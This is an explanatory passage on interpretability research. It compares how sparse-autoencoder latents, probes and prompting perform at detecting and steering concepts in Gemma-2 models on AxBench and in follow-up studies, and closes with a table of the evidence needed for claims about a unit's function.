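*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests both detection and steering, and its results show how much performance on the two can differ. It uses 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts come from the published labels of SAE latents for these models, so every concept has a latent that supposedly stands for it.

For detection, each method had to distinguish texts that contain a concept from texts that don't, including some that use a related word in a different sense. The score was the probability that a text with the concept ranked above one without it. For steering, each method had to make the model include the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how relevant it was and how fluent it was. The overall score was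 the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scored 0 overall.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not applicable |
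| SAE latent chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The difference in means, one of the simplest methods possible, subtracts the average activations for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. It beat the SAE latents on both tasks, though Wu and colleagues note that such methods, unlike SAEs, need a list of concepts in advance.

The linear probe was one of the best methods for detection and one of the worst for steering, so a direction can provide excellent evidence about a concept and still be a poor way to make the model talk about it. Counting words, which doesn't use the model's internals, did almost as well as the best probes at detection. This is a reason for caution about the detection test itself.

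The two rows for SAEs are the most informative about labels. Detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917 when Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose a latent for each concept. The dictionary often contained a good detector other than the latent with the matching label. They attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance to the automatic labels, which tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract patterns. However, better detection didn't lead to better steering.

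#### Choosing latents by what they do

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, explain this by distinguishing input features, which track patterns in the text, from output features, which have a recognisable effect on what the model writes. Latents rarely scored highly as both. One latent in an early layer fired on "primary", and its vocabulary projection also gave "primary". Raising it strongly made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary", rather than write about anything primary. The texts that most activated a latent in a later layer had nothing to do with hair, but raising that latent produced fluent sentences about hair.

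Arad and colleagues looked for output features by raising each latent once on a neutral prompt and measuring whether the words from its vocabulary projection became more likely. When they kept only the latents with high scores, SAE steering on Gemma-2-9B scored 0.546 in one layer and 0.470 in the other, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in AxBench. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, had scored 0.602 and 0.580, and prompting had scored about 1.07 in both layers.

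Even without the selection, the SAEs scored 0.293 and 0.387, so other differences in the set-up account for part of this improvement, and for most of it in the second layer. The selection also drops concepts whose latents steer badly, while the scores for LoRA and prompting cover all 500 concepts. The result shows that some latents steer well and that a quick test can find them. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also concludes that the latents whose activations correlate best with a behaviour are not the best choice for steering.

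In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied to AxBench more directly by replacing the labels. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each tag, they looked for latents that fire often in posts with the tag and rarely in others, then kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs. With these labels, steering came close to AxBench's score for LoRA on several sites, but it fell short of prompting.

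The method worked nearly as well without its one causal step, a filter based on the output score. Labels based only on when a latent fires still predicted what it would do. This is good evidence that a carefully chosen label can be right about both when a latent fires and what it does, at least for the best 50 matches with popular topics.

The comparison with AxBench is less reliable. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, so those concepts may be easier. Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one steering strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing a separate strength for each concept. The reply doesn't repeat the detection test, so the SAEs' poor result on that test still stands.

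Successful steering, which Jørgensen and Hansen suggest can confirm a latent's true label, shows that the latent's direction can push the model towards a topic, but not that the model normally relies on that direction. To show that the model uses a concept, a researcher also has to remove or correct the concept in cases where the model already has it.

### The evidence that each claim needs

For the dog unit, the requirements are as follows:

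| Claim | Evidence required | Common evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The unit detects dogs | It fires on most dogs and little else, in photographs chosen without looking at its activations. These include wolves, foxes and toy dogs, and rival labels fit worse. | The photographs that activate it most all show dogs. "Dog" is the best label on a fixed list. |
| The unit represents dogs | It detects dogs, and the network relies on it for some stated task. When it fires on a wolf and the output is wrong, correcting only the unit's value improves the output in the way that "dog" predicts and "dog or wolf" doesn't. | A probe for dogs is accurate, even with a good control task. The unit sometimes fires on wolves, and the researcher simply calls this an error. |
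| The network uses the unit's information about dogs to write captions | Changing the unit within its normal range alters what captions say about dogs and leaves the rest mostly intact. The effect runs through a pathway that is active in normal operation, and is larger than that of comparable random changes. | Removing the unit lowers overall accuracy. Raising it far above its normal maximum makes the network mention dogs. |
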